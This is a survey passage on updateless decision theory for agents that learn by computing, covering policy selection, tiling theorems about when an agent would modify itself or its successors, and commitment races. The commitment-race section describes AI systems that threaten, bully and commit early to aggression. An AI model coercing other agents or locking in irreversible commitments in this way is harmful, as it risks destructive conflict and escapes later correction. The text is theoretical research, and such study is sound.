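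This matters under logical uncertainty, where it is unclear which prior an agent should use. Demski thought that an agent might get strong guarantees for all-upside cases and need a rougher compromise, such as policy selection, for the others. Asymptotic decision theory, an earlier proposal for agents that use inductors, already handled some all-upside cases without making agents pay in the mugging. Demski later said that he still used the distinction in his thinking, but that splitting the problem in two had not yet helped significantly.

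### Choosing the stage

Logical induction's guarantees apply in the long run, so an inductor's early prices may be almost arbitrary. In "Predictable Exploration", Demski wrote of "the madness of the early stages" and wanted to make decisions at the earliest stage that could make them sensibly, but he could not say what "sensibly" should mean. If f grows more slowly, the agent pays in muggings over easier facts but takes longer to learn reasonable policies. Demski considered this a real trade-off, because an agent that pays over easier facts has to take crazier possibilities seriously.

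Demski's example in the discussion of "Two Types of Updatelessness" is a mugging that depends on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime. An agent can quickly improve its guess about this in many ways, and Demski asked how many of them it should use before deciding whether to take the gamble. Suppose the number has about 100 digits, and Omega asks for $10 if it is not prime and pays $100 if it is. An agent that knows only the size of the number gives it about 1 chance in 230 of being prime, values paying at about −$9.50, and refuses. If the agent then finds that the number has no factor below a million, the chance rises to about 11 per cent and the value of paying to about $1.76, so the agent pays. If it then proves that the number is not prime, it refuses again. All three answers come from sensible beliefs, and Demski saw no natural line between being too updateless and not updateless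 enough.

Stopping early also fails if the agent starts out knowing the fact it was meant to choose without. In another of Demski's examples, a creator runs an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers, which the agent dislikes doing but prefers to never existing. The early stage chooses to plant them if it does not yet know whether the agent exists. But if the inductor starts with axioms about the agent, or with the agent's observations, it may already have inferred that the agent exists, however early it chooses.

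Several people suggested ways to improve the timing. Stuart Armstrong asked whether an agent could look for muggings at the very beginning and decide as soon as it detected one. Demski answered that an inductor's initial beliefs would not be good enough to detect them. In a later exchange, Richard Ngo suggested letting an even earlier market choose how the early market chooses. Martín Soto replied that more stages give more protection against learning the wrong facts, but they also give power to an earlier and sillier chooser. He considered the general problem unsolvable, because a market state that is too early has too little information and one that is too late has too much. He argued that to know which information to admit, the designer must already have thought about it or have been lucky with the prior.

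Demski replied to Ngo that it would be better to respect human intuitions about what an agent should ignore. He thought an AI system that ignores too much could give up control to entities that people do not believe exist, and one that ignores too little could miss chances to coordinate with similar agents elsewhere in the multiverse.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* offers a different rule, which sorts facts by how the predictor treats them. In its example, a first bit is 0 or 1 with equal chances, and a second bit matches it 75 per cent of the time. Omega asks the agent for $1 if the second bit is 0. If the second bit is 1, Omega gives the agent $2, provided the agent would have paid had it been 0. An agent that pays regardless of the first bit averages 50 cents. An agent that looks at the first bit and pays only when it is 1 averages 62.5 cents, because paying is worth $1.25 in that case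 and −25 cents when the first bit is 0.

Looking at the first bit helps only if Omega holds that bit fixed when it asks what the agent would have done had the second bit been different. More generally, the agent should learn everything the predictor holds fixed and choose a policy for the rest. This is a better rule than "choose early", but it is hard to apply to an inductor. The proof uses classical probability, which does not quite fit logical induction, and an inductor learns many facts at once as its traders gain computing time. The agent would also have to know which parts of mathematics Omega holds fixed when it supposes that a digit of pi is different, and nobody has a general account of that.

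### Whether proof search leaves any suitable stage

An agent that searches for proofs could also try to choose its policy early, by considering only short proofs. A comment under "Predictable Exploration" argued that this probably cannot work. It used a version of Agent Simulates Predictor in which the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic, and Omega spends a limited time searching for a proof that the agent takes one box. Omega can also assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic itself cannot prove.

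If the agent had only a very short time, it could reason that taking one box would leave a short proof for Omega to find, and so would bring $1,000,000. But the agent has more time than Omega and needs a reason to stop. According to the comment, two things would have to be true at once:

- It is early enough that Omega could still prove what the agent does if it acted now.
- It is late enough that the agent can check that Omega will make no false prediction in its limited time, and so knows it will never get the money from both boxes.

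The obstacle is a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Löb's theorem implies that a formal system can prove "if this claim is provable, it is true" only for claims that it can already prove, so a consistent system cannot prove this for every claim. According to the comment, it is very unlikely that any proof length would meet both conditions. An inductor is quite likely to have a suitable stage, because it can learn to trust the output of a stronger system, within limits, without a proof that the predictor is reliable. The comparison was informal, and the comment did not prove either half of it.

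Another commenter, under "Two Types of Updatelessness", reached a similar conclusion about counterfactual mugging. In their model, the agent searches short proofs, the predictor searches medium ones, and finding the value of the logical coin requires a long proof. The agent considers both values of the coin and adds up the utilities it can prove for each action. With stakes of $100 and $10,000, it proves that paying yields a total of $9,900, finds no proof of a higher total for refusing, and pays.

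The commenter was dissatisfied because only people outside the model know that the coin is hard. If there were a medium proof that the coin had its reward value, the predictor could derive "if the coin had the other value, the agent would pay" for every agent, since the premise would be false. It would then also reward agents that refuse to pay. The agent cannot rule this out, so it pays without knowing what would happen if it refused. The commenter concluded that an agent too weak to find the coin's value is also too weak to prove that the coin is hard, and expected inductors to have the same problem.

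Demski disagreed about inductors, arguing that they could guess from experience or from cryptographic assumptions that a particular coin is hard. The commenter allowed that he might be right, and thought that in that case the agent could spend a small fixed time choosing a successor program, which is essentially policy selection. Inductors seem better suited to this, because a good estimate of difficulty is enough for choosing a policy. But the estimate has to be good at the early stage, when logical induction guarantees very little.

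### Demski's verdict and his later objections

Demski thought policy selection cleanly solved more problems than any other makeshift method he knew of, but he called it "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight". It was a procedure with an unexplained setting, and he had wanted a theory that would clarify what updatelessness means for logical facts.

He also believed that no setting would let it solve a puzzle called Troll Bridge, whose main ideas he credited to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 10 for crossing safely. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, exactly when the agent crosses as an experiment. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only as an experiment, and the bridge would explode. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove "if it is provable that crossing is bad,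 then crossing is bad". By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that crossing is bad, so it stays on its side.

A slower f delays this proof, but as long as f keeps growing, the early stage eventually finds it. Demski had not checked the argument in detail. Christiano doubted it and suggested testing it on a trader who starts with 90 per cent of the market's wealth and wants to cross. Demski expected the proof to bankrupt that trader, at least in inductors whose prices jump to $1 when a proof appears, but agreed that someone should check.

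Policy selection also provides only limited reflective stability. An agent could choose one policy for a whole series of decisions, and Demski thought such a policy would probably not replace itself with another that runs about as fast. But the agent could not revise its early choice. Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without coming into conflict with its earlier self, and he did not expect policy selection to lead to one.

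A commenter on "Two Types of Updatelessness" thought this made such theories a waste of time, because an AI system would soon abandon any decision theory that was not fully updateless. Demski replied that full updatelessness might be impossible to combine with logical induction. If so, researchers might have to give up reflective stability and find another way to get its benefits.

By June 2019 he had become more doubtful about the goal itself. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, he argued that thinking for longer is a kind of updating, which updateless decision theory is supposed to avoid. He discussed UDT 2, a version that represents policies as programs and lets the agent decide how long to think before committing to one. Policy selection is similar, since its early stage can choose to wait. But to wait at the right times, the early stage must at least know how poor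 its beliefs are, and logical induction does not guarantee that it will.

His other objection concerned interactions between updateless agents. An updateless agent does well against agents that update, because it can settle its policy first and leave them to respond. When two updateless agents meet, each wants to settle its policy before the other, in what Demski called "a race to make the most uninformed decision". In the usual explanations, players reach an equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best response to the others', by learning from repeated play, real or imagined. An agent that chooses before learning anything cannot do this. Repetition also makes many more equilibria possible, some very bad for everyone, so the players have to learn which one they are in.

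Demski compared the difficulty to choosing moral principles behind a veil of ignorance, as if people did not know their own place in society. A single agent can coordinate with its later selves from behind such a veil because they share a prior, but different agents have no reason to expect that they share one. People's beliefs are alike largely because they have learned about the same world, and an updateless agent sets that learning aside.

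One commenter replied that no strategy in a game is best against every opponent, so no decision theory could be expected to provide one. Demski said he was not asking for one. He wanted a way to think about games that was as satisfying as decision theory's treatment of a single agent in an uncertain environment, where it can at least identify the best choice given the agent's uncertainty.

He still thought it worth being updateless about ordinary evidence, but wrote that updatelessness did not seem to make sense for logical uncertainty. This made him uncomfortable, because he doubted that the two kinds of uncertainty could be cleanly separated. He suggested that an agent might learn to be updateless. Researchers would still aim to solve the problems that updateless decision theory gets right, but they would try to specify properties of the agent's learning that approximate the updateless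 ideal instead of relying on a fixed prior.

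## Attempts to rebuild a usable prior, 2021–2026

Demski's policy selection had left open how early a logical inductor should choose the agent's policy. In the 2020s several researchers looked for a better starting point than an inductor's early beliefs. Demski also tried to prove an old claim about updateless decision theory (UDT), that agents using it would not want to change how they decide.

### A set of priors in place of one

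An agent smaller than the world cannot hold a prior detailed enough to describe the world. In infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and collaborators developed in the early 2020s, the agent holds a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent rates each policy by its expected utility under whichever distribution in the set is worst for that policy, then chooses the policy with the highest rating.

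To handle a predictor in this scheme, the agent considers one world for each prediction and supposes that it would receive an unlimited reward if it ever acted against the prediction. Only the worst case counts, so worlds with a wrong prediction don't affect its choice. In counterfactual mugging, Omega either predicts that the agent will pay and gives it $100 after tails, or predicts that it will refuse and gives it nothing. The worst result is $45 if the agent pays and zero if it refuses, so it plans to pay.

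The agent can also update without abandoning this plan. When the coin lands heads, a Bayesian agent stops counting the utility it expected from tails, but an infra-Bayesian agent keeps a record of that utility for each world. Here it is either $50 (half of $100) or nothing. Paying therefore still scores −5 + 50 = 45, and refusing still scores zero.

Kosoy thinks an agent should be updateless about physics but should learn about logic. In a discussion with Demski, she argued that no agent can both keep perfectly to its prior and learn, because learning means eventually giving up on the worlds that the evidence excludes. Her related theory, formal computational realism, includes a matching standard of success, under which an agent's losses from its initial ignorance must become negligible in the long run. She expected agents that meet this standard to eventually act on what they have learned,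 but she had not proved it. Such an agent would presumably pay after a coin toss but refuse after calculating a digit of pi.

### Observations an agent can plan for

UDT1.01, a proposal for agents that learn by thinking, starts by distinguishing plannable from unplanned observations. An observation is plannable if the agent can write down its response in advance, as it can for a coin landing heads. Anything else that affects what the agent does is an unplanned observation. For example, an agent comparing policies may have to estimate how much its conduct in wartime affects the chance of war. The estimate works like an observation because a different result would change what the agent does, but the agent's policy has no entry for it.

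The agent could try to plan for its estimates too. Its policy would then need an entry for every estimate it might make, and choosing those entries would require further estimates. For example, the agent might have to estimate how an action taken after estimating its influence at 0.03 affects utility in the case where the estimate is −0.02. These new estimates are also unplanned, and planning for them would require still more.

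Even without this regress, a complete policy soon becomes too large to hold, as Garrabrant had argued, and the environment becomes too large to describe. If it can react to the whole policy, as a predictor does, a full description for n yes-or-no observations takes about

$$2^{2^n}$$

numbers, which is one for each policy if the agent has two actions to choose from. With five observations, that is about 4.3 billion numbers. A modest calculation passes through far more than five steps that could have gone either way.

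Ignoring unplanned observations would be costly, because an agent that can respond to a fact does at least as well on average as one that cannot. If f(x, y) is the payoff from action y when x is the case, then

$$\max_y E\,[f(x,y)] \;\le\; E\,\big[\max_y f(x,y)\big]$$

provided that the agent's choice does not affect the chances of x. Suppose an agent wins $1 for correctly guessing whether a digit is even. A blind guess is worth 50 cents, and an informed one is worth the full dollar. A table that lists the right guess for each case also earns the dollar, and where a predictor is involved a table can even beat updating. But to write the table, the agent must already know the payoffs, and the payoffs are often what it learns by thinking.

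UDT1.01 therefore leaves these observations unplanned and aims at a more modest standard. By its own estimates, the agent should never do worse than it would by committing to a fixed response to each plannable observation. At each plannable observation, the agent may run a mixture of algorithms on whatever it has worked out so far. The main result is that, by the agent's estimates, moving a small share of the mixture to UDT1.01 is at least as good as moving the same share to any other algorithm. If this holds for every mixture, the best one consists of UDT1.01 alone. The algorithm itself works in small steps, using the agent's current estimates to shift a little probability towards the action that most improves utility across all situations.

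The proof relies on strong assumptions about the estimates, and one cannot simply use a logical inductor to supply those estimates. The standard also leaves the original problem unsolved. An agent that has calculated the digit of pi without first planning for the answer will estimate that it gains nothing by paying Omega, and UDT1.01 has no rule for returning to an earlier estimate.

### Extra conditions on an inductor

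A more direct approach is to strengthen logical induction until it can support UDT. Martín Soto worked on this with Demski during a research fellowship in the summer of 2023. *Martín Soto CV* lists the outcome as a technical report with Demski and Alex Appel, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*. The three specified additional rationality conditions for the inductor's beliefs that were enough to define a version of UDT.

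The criterion that Garrabrant and colleagues set for an inductor places few constraints on its beliefs about sentences too long for the market to have reached, so further conditions are needed. For example, an inductor might be confident that Omega rewards every agent that pays, but not assign a sensible probability to Omega rewarding one particular agent whose description runs to a billion symbols. To help with this, Soto proposed a condition called universal instantiation, which requires an inductor to believe every instance of a general claim, however long, at least as strongly as it believes the claim itself.

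Demski and colleagues later wrote that the version of UDT from this work was "not a very good one". It also did not lead to a tiling theorem, a proof that the agent would not prefer to modify how it or its successors decide.

### The first tiling theorems for updateless decision theory

People had recommended UDT for its stability since 2009, but when Demski and colleagues wrote "Understanding Trust", they knew of no published tiling theorem for it. Earlier work on tiling dealt with agents that take an action only after proving that it meets some standard. Löb's theorem makes it hard for such an agent to trust a successor that relies on the same axioms. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that this obstacle does not arise for agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not prove that any such agent tiles.

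Demski had come to prefer probabilities for another reason. In the discussion under *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), his call for people to work on tiling with him, he said he had lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem. He thought trying to prove that each action is safe was a worse plan than proving that the whole system has some safety property and will keep it.

"Understanding Trust" divides an agent's life into moments, each with one decision. An earlier moment trusts a later one if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the later one. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they force the agent to respond in a particular way to particular observations. Every such action has an imitation that looks the same from outside. For instance, a robot that could rewire itself with a soldering iron could also pretend to use the iron.

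Demski and colleagues define the effective policy of a given policy as the result of replacing each self-modification with an imitation of it and adding the responses that the modification would have forced. Suppose an agent learns the rules of counterfactual mugging before the toss and can rewire itself to pay. The policy "rewire, and otherwise refuse" has the same effective policy as "pretend to rewire, and pay", and an onlooker could not tell the two policies apart.

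The theorem for UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, needs only one assumption, Policy Fairness, which requires any two policies with the same effective policy to have the same expected utility. No tiling theorem is possible without some assumption of this kind, because the environment could punish agents for not modifying themselves. Demski and colleagues think it fair for an environment to punish an agent for walking east, since the agent could walk another way, but unfair to punish it for being written in C++ instead of Python.

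UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself, because every self-modifying policy has an effective policy that contains no self-modification, and under Policy Fairness the two are equally good. In the mugging, the agent that rewires itself and the agent that pretends to and then pays both have an expected payoff of $45.

Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because the theorem hardly involves trust. UDT 1.1 makes one enormous decision, and even if it repeats the calculation later, it does no significant reasoning about its later self. A powerful agent would have to think afresh in new situations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had therefore proposed what they called the Vingean principle, which requires a tiling result to allow for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do.

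### Trusting a later decision without predicting it

UDT 1.0 looks more promising, because it chooses its response to each observation separately and can be uncertain about its other responses. Its known weakness is the two-button trap, where it can choose red for $5 instead of green for $10. An agent that foresaw the trap would have reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1, so any theorem has to exclude such cases.

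The simplest way is to assume that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses also looks at least as good when the agent considers it alone. The two buttons violate this assumption, since pressing green twice is the better policy but pressing green once looks worse. With this assumption and Policy Fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. However, the agent then trusts itself only because its designers assumed that it believes its own decisions are good.

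Demski and colleagues wanted the agent to reach that conclusion by reasoning about how it decides. Their main theorem for UDT 1.0 replaces the simple assumption with these five:

- Limited Self-Modification: a self-modifying action fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and cannot force a further self-modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: a self-modifying action has the same expected utility as its imitation, given that the agent would have made the forced response anyway.
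- Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent considers the best pair of responses to two observations. It expects to do at least as well when it knows only that its other response will be the one from the best pair as it would if it knew what that response was.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the response that looks best on its own at the other observation also belongs to the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will do whatever UDT 1.0 recommends at each observation, though it may not know what that will be.

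To see how these fit together, let m be a self-modifying action, let m with a hat be its imitation, and let b be the response that m forces elsewhere. Let V(a, a′) be the agent's expected utility if it does a now and a′ at the other observation. Then

$$E(u \mid m) = V(\hat m, b) \;\le\; \max_{a,\,a'} V(a,a') \;\le\; \max_a E(u \mid a,\, b^*) \;=\; \max_a E(u \mid a)$$

where a ranges over actions that modify nothing, and b* stands for the bare statement that the other response is the one from the best pair. The opening equality is Fine-Grained Fairness, and Limited Self-Modification ensures that there is only one forced response to consider. No single pair can beat the best pair, which gives the next step. Faith in Joint Argmax lets the agent replace the particular response with the bare statement. By Action Coordination, that statement amounts to "I will do whatever UDT 1.0 recommends there",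 and since the agent is already certain of this, the condition can be dropped. Modifying itself is therefore no better than the best ordinary action.

This is much closer to trust. The agent does not know what it will do later, but because it knows how it will decide, it concludes that it has no reason to interfere.

The assumptions are demanding, though, and Demski and colleagues describe all their results as mathematical sketches. They think the limits on self-modification could be relaxed a good deal, but not removed for an agent that learns from experience. If a modification changes the agent permanently, the agent never reaches a point where it has seen all the consequences, so it cannot learn whether such modifications are a good idea.

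Demski and colleagues are more troubled by Faith in Joint Argmax. Suppose an agent estimates that pressing green later is worth $6 and pressing red is worth $5, but expects only $5.50 from "whichever button I turn out to rate higher", because it suspects it will make mistakes. It would rather commit to green now. The assumption rules this out by requiring the agent either to know exactly how good its later choice will be or to overestimate it. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

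The proof also places one expectation inside another, so the agent must assign probabilities to its own probabilities. MIRI's researchers already had two tools for this, but no real machine could run either. In 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky and others described a framework for probabilities that refer to themselves. Taylor, Christiano and Fallenstein later worked on reflective oracles, imaginary devices that let a program foresee the output of any program, including itself. Demski notes in *Seeking Collaborators* that reflective oracles also make trust too easy, because an agent that can foresee everything its successor will do doesn't need more abstract reasons to trust it.

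### Whether an updateless agent would endorse itself

Before these theorems came out, a commenter told Demski that the stability claim was probably false for the evidential form of UDT, which Demski and colleagues also use. The agent that decides later makes a different decision from the agent that could modify it earlier, and the two decisions may be evidence about different things. According to the commenter, the earlier agent should not want the later one to act on correlations that the earlier agent does not share.

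Suppose a person builds an AI system that will meet a stranger who reasons much as it does. Cooperating costs the system $10, and the stranger's cooperation is worth $100 to it. The stranger is 90 per cent likely to cooperate if the system does and 40 per cent likely if it does not. The system expects $80 from cooperating and $40 from refusing, so it cooperates. The builder can foresee this, but the builder's own decisions are no evidence about the stranger, who remains 90 per cent likely to cooperate whatever the builder does. Forcing the system to refuse would therefore raise the expected result from $80 to $90. So the builder has a reason to interfere, even if the builder and the system share the same goals, prior and decision theory.

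Fine-Grained Fairness excludes this case because it requires the builder to value a forced refusal at $40, the same as if the system had refused of its own accord. Demski gave a similar answer at the time, saying that any tiling argument depends on assumptions and that this one needs an action to have the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that enforces it. He regarded the two as differing in how an agent arrives at its policy, which a fair environment ignores.

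The commenter agreed that the assumption would defeat the counterexample, but called it a big assumption and would not rely on it in practice. In their example, a person decides whether to program an AI to do something, and a thousand years later a superintelligence using a computer the size of Jupiter decides whether to do it. The person's choice is probably correlated mostly with the choices of other evolved creatures, and the superintelligence's mostly with those of other superintelligences. Demski answered that he treats such assumptions as sanity checks. He would count it as a success if UDT failed to tile without them but still picked a sensible successor, though he thought UDT might well need to be generalised.

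The objection denies one of the theorems' assumptions, so it does not refute them. But it weakens the case that real updateless agents would be stable, most of all in the cases where logical updatelessness matters. In those cases, a weak early reasoner has to trust a much stronger later one, and the more their thinking differs, the less reason there is to expect their decisions to be evidence about the same things.

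### When to act as if one had updated

The theorems concern agents with an ordinary prior. When Demski and colleagues tried to extend them to agents that learn by computing, the obstacle was that an inductor's early beliefs make a terrible prior. They wanted such an agent to use later information well whenever it safely could, and they used a new version of counterfactual mugging to explain when doing so is safe.

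In this version, Omega's coin is biased. Omega picks the chance of heads uniformly at random from 0 to 1 and lets the agent watch some demonstration flips before the toss that counts. As before, Omega asks for $10 after heads and may pay $100 after tails. The right policy depends on what Omega considers when it asks whether the agent would have paid.

If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the demonstration flips the agent actually saw, the agent should pay when those flips put the probability of heads below 10/11 and refuse when they put it above. This is the same threshold as for "even" in Garrabrant's failed construction. If all n demonstration flips land heads, the probability that the next one does too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight heads, that is 90 per cent, and paying is worth $1. After nine, the agent is exactly at the threshold. After ten, paying is worth about −83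 cents and the agent refuses. UDT 1.1 recommends these choices from its original prior, but to an observer the agent would seem to have simply updated on the demonstration flips.

Alternatively, Omega might calculate the agent's overall probability of paying, across every series of demonstration flips the agent might have seen, and give the $100 with that probability. The agent should then pay regardless of the flips it sees. Always paying is worth $45, as with a fair coin, because the average coin is fair.

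Suppose an agent that otherwise always pays considers refusing after ten heads in a row. Refusing saves it 83 cents on average across all possible outcomes, because the chance of seeing ten heads and then losing the toss is 1/12. If Omega considers only the flips the agent saw, refusing costs 76 cents in lost prizes, so refusing is slightly better. If Omega counts every series, ten heads make up 1/11 of the total. Refusing then lowers the chance of the prize after every possible series, at an average cost of $4.55.

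UDT 1.1 therefore uses a piece of evidence exactly when Omega holds that evidence fixed. "Doubts about Updatelessness" recommends the same rule for facts that an agent learns by computing. Demski and colleagues put the idea in general terms by splitting an expectation into branches, one for each observation o:

$$E(u \mid \phi) = \sum_{o} p(o \mid \phi)\, E(u \mid \phi, o)$$

Here φ is the supposition that the agent responds in some way to one particular observation. If supposing φ hardly changes the probability of any branch, or the expected utility in branches other than the agent's own, then the agent only has to consider its own branch. It behaves as if it had updated on the observation, unless it sees a reason not to.

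If an inductor's early stage worked like this, its poor beliefs would do less harm, because later and better beliefs would guide most actions. The early beliefs would still determine which branches seem to affect one another, so a sufficiently confused prior could imply such effects everywhere. The formula also requires a list of possible observations, and an agent that learns by thinking has no obvious list.

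### Belief states as observations

When an agent thinks for longer, its beliefs change even without new sensory input. A list of the theorems it has proved does not capture this change, because much of what it gains is a better sense of what is likely. Demski and colleagues therefore propose treating the agent's belief state, meaning all of its probabilities, as the observation. A policy then assigns an action to every belief state the agent might reach.

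This is difficult because, at any time, an inductor has assigned probabilities to only finitely many sentences. To compare policies, it would need a probability for sentences such as "tomorrow's complete list of probabilities will be the following", and a sentence that writes out the whole list is far longer than any in its current list. UDT would have to average over events for which the inductor has no meaningful probabilities.

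Sam Eisenstat proposed a way round this in unpublished work that Demski and colleagues summarise under the name Bayesian logical induction. Each day, the method separates small sentences from large ones, and traders buy and sell only the small ones. No trader can profit from the prices of large sentences, so a designer can set those prices freely and still have a logical inductor. Eisenstat uses that freedom to give the inductor orderly beliefs about its own future prices.

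He starts from an inductor whose prices already obey the basic rules of probability each day, and rounds the prices so that only finitely many lists are possible for any given day. Small sentences keep their rounded prices. If the inductor supposes that a later day's list will be Q, it must give every sentence the probability that Q gives it, and if it supposes lists for several days, it must follow the latest. Finally, its current price for a sentence φ must be the average of the prices it might have the next day:

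$$P_{n-1}(\phi) = \sum_{Q} P_{n-1}(\text{day } n\text{'s list is } Q)\; Q[\phi]$$

where Q[φ] is the price of φ in the list Q. Every change in the inductor's prices then counts as a Bayesian update on the sentence that gives the new list. Results that reached the 2016 universal inductor unannounced, through its traders, now arrive as something a policy can respond to.

Suppose "the digit is even" costs 50 cents today, and the traders will finish calculating the digit tomorrow. The inductor could give probability one half to a list in which the price is $1 and one half to a list in which it is zero, which average to 50 cents. Today, the two lists are like heads and tails. If the agent also understands how Omega works, it assigns a value of $45 to the policy of paying when the price reaches $1. Tomorrow it can know that the digit is even and still pay, without anyone having to imagine what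 arithmetic would be like if the digit were odd.

However, Eisenstat's rules do not guarantee sensible expectations of this kind. They also allow an inductor to be certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's. It would then give any change probability zero, and the agent would have no basis for choosing a response if one occurred. The inductor's beliefs about small sentences would probably conflict with this certainty, because inductors learn from experience that prices move. But the rules do not force its beliefs about large sentences to agree with those about small ones, and Demski and colleagues conclude that the proposal is incomplete.

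UDT must also estimate what would follow if the agent responded to a given state of belief in a given way, and a sentence about such a response is also large. Universal instantiation might help here by letting the inductor apply what it has learned about agents that pay to an agent that pays in one enormous, exactly specified state. Demski and colleagues suggest adding a requirement on expected values, such as that the expectation of A + B equal the sum of the expectations of A and B. They conjecture that some combination of these conditions would let UDT 1.0 work with computational uncertainty and lead to a more realistic tiling theorem. They have not proved this, and they expect that even this theorem would be "woefully unrealistic".

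### Later work on trust

Demski has continued to work on tiling. In 2024 he believed he was the only one of its earlier researchers still doing so. In *Understanding Trust project update*, from January 2026, he calls his next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), an incremental improvement. "Understanding Trust" treats self-modifying actions as a separate category and their effects as certain. In *Communication & Trust*, any action might disrupt the agent's computation, and the agent must estimate the probability. This is more realistic because a machine can damage itself by accident as well as rewrite itself on purpose.

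The paper grew out of a suggestion from Garrabrant. In his writing notes (abramdemski, 2025), Demski recalls that after he gave a conference talk on his theorems, Garrabrant became excited about improving them by letting instances of UDT communicate. Demski's first informal proof was wrong, and he discarded several drafts of a formal one.

Eisenstat also has a limited tiling result for agents that make decisions with a logical inductor. In 2024, Demski hoped to extend it using the work with Soto. He has since offered to supervise a research project, described in MATS's *Abram Demski*, that instead concerns trust "in the updateful case". One inductor represents the progress of human science and philosophy, another represents the progress of AI, and the aim is to work out when one should trust the other.

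## The case against ignoring what one has computed, 2019–2026

Researchers looking for a better prior assumed that an agent should, if possible, choose as though it had not done certain calculations. From 2019, several people, including some who had tried to build such agents, argued that this goal was wrong, or right only in special cases. Their doubts began with interactions between such agents.

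### Races to commit

In June 2019 Demski pointed out that two updateless agents would each want to settle on a policy before the other did. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, extended the point to all agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to a credible threat. Whichever agent commits first can therefore largely control the other. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve, and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

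A commitment comes "first", regardless of clock time, if the other agent learns of it before choosing, perhaps just by thinking. An agent that works out what its rival will do is in the same position as one that has seen the rival's move. It will adapt, and a rival that predicts this can take advantage of the agent.

A small example shows how the race goes wrong. Two agents can each commit to aggression now, or wait and think. If only one commits, it gains 10, and the other gives way and loses 10. If both wait, they settle at 0. If both commit, they fight and lose 100 each. An agent that gives its rival a probability q of committing compares

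$$\text{commit: } 10(1-q) - 100q \qquad \text{wait: } -10q$$

and prefers to commit if q is below 10 per cent. If both agents start at 5 per cent, each values committing at 4.5 and waiting at −0.5, so both commit and both lose 100. A little more thought might have told each of them that the other was reasoning the same way, but the other could have used that time to commit.

Kokotajlo considers logical updatelessness an especially dangerous case, because becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. A real agent has to decide how long to think about game theory before becoming updateless. The pressure to commit early is worse for agents that bargain by predicting each other instead of communicating, since they cannot bluff and anything they think may affect what the others do.

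Agents that only want to resist bullying can also end up fighting. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems commit themselves to punishing bullies, but one judges demands by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Nash's rule maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they are dividing 100 units, and the system that follows Nash's rule can use at most 50. Nash's rule gives them 50 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives that system about 33 and the other about 67. Each system therefore demands more than the other's rule allows, 50 and about 67 units respectively, and regards the other as a bully.

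Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent system might fail to foresee the danger of a commitment race, because the incentive to commit early could make it act before it is as wise as people already are, at least about commitments. People rarely ruin each other this way, but they also cannot bind themselves by editing their own code. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he had been unable to commit to anything. He was not certain that races would be a serious problem. A later proposal would make every commitment provisional for a fixed period, after which each party could confirm or withdraw its commitment after seeing what the others had decided. This would prevent some clashes between commitments, though the waiting period could cause new races.

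### Learning and strategic ignorance

In February 2024 Soto generalized from his work with Demski, arguing that any commitment trades the benefits of learning against the strategic benefits of not letting one's actions depend on what one learns. He was responding to people who dismissed problems about bargaining or conflict on the grounds that superintelligences would be updateless.

If a quiz host may ask an agent whether the trillionth digit of pi is even, the agent has a reason to find out. But if it may also meet Omega, it has a reason not to let the digit affect what it does. An agent that foresaw both encounters exactly could get both benefits by committing to use the digit for the quiz and ignore it when it meets Omega. However, agents seldom know which situations they will face, which facts they could learn, or how those facts will be useful.

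Soto argues that if the agent learned everything and decided afterwards what to use, that decision would depend on everything it had learned, which brings back the original problem. If the decision did not depend on what the agent had learned, the agent would be updateless about that information.

The possible compromises also do not lie on a single scale. With three facts, there are eight sets of facts that an agent could commit to ignoring, and ignoring only the first fact is neither more nor less updateless than ignoring only the second. With infinitely many facts, most of the sets have no program that describes them. The agent has to choose among the available programs, knowing only some of what each would ignore, and investigating one further may reveal a fact the agent would have been better off ignoring. Soto thinks his work with Demski only made it clearer that a theory of updatelessness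 has a free parameter, namely what to update on.

An agent can be unable to correct a bad commitment. In the example above, suppose half of all rivals commit. Committing then loses 45 on average and waiting loses 5. An agent that had waited could learn this and adjust, but one that committed because of its 5 per cent estimate can no longer respond. Soto calls this a trapped prior. The agent's early beliefs determine both how it acts and which later evidence it will act on.

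Agents with different priors may also make incompatible commitments, and Soto doubts that greater intelligence would solve this problem. A Go program that improves can beat humans more easily, but not a copy of itself. More capable agents would find better ways both to cooperate and to take a larger share. Soto estimated a less than 50 per cent chance that most superintelligences would converge on one high level of updatelessness and coordinate easily.

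Soto also asked whether competition would favour updateless agents. A gambler who stakes everything on each favourable bet maximises expected wealth but will almost certainly go broke, while one who stakes a suitable fraction survives. Agents that stake everything on their priors might die out in the same way. But agents that always adapt to their rivals might lose most of their resources to those rivals, and he did not claim to know which effect would be stronger.

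### What a fixed prior recommends

Yudkowsky objected that updatelessness does not mean refusing to learn or fearing information. An updateless agent responds to new information as its earlier self would have wanted, so unless someone specifically punishes it for knowing something, it never needs to remain ignorant. This is right about the definition. If Π contains every policy, it includes the policy of an agent that updates, so by the prior p

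$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} E_p(u \mid \pi) \;\ge\; E_p(u \mid \pi_{\text{upd}})$$

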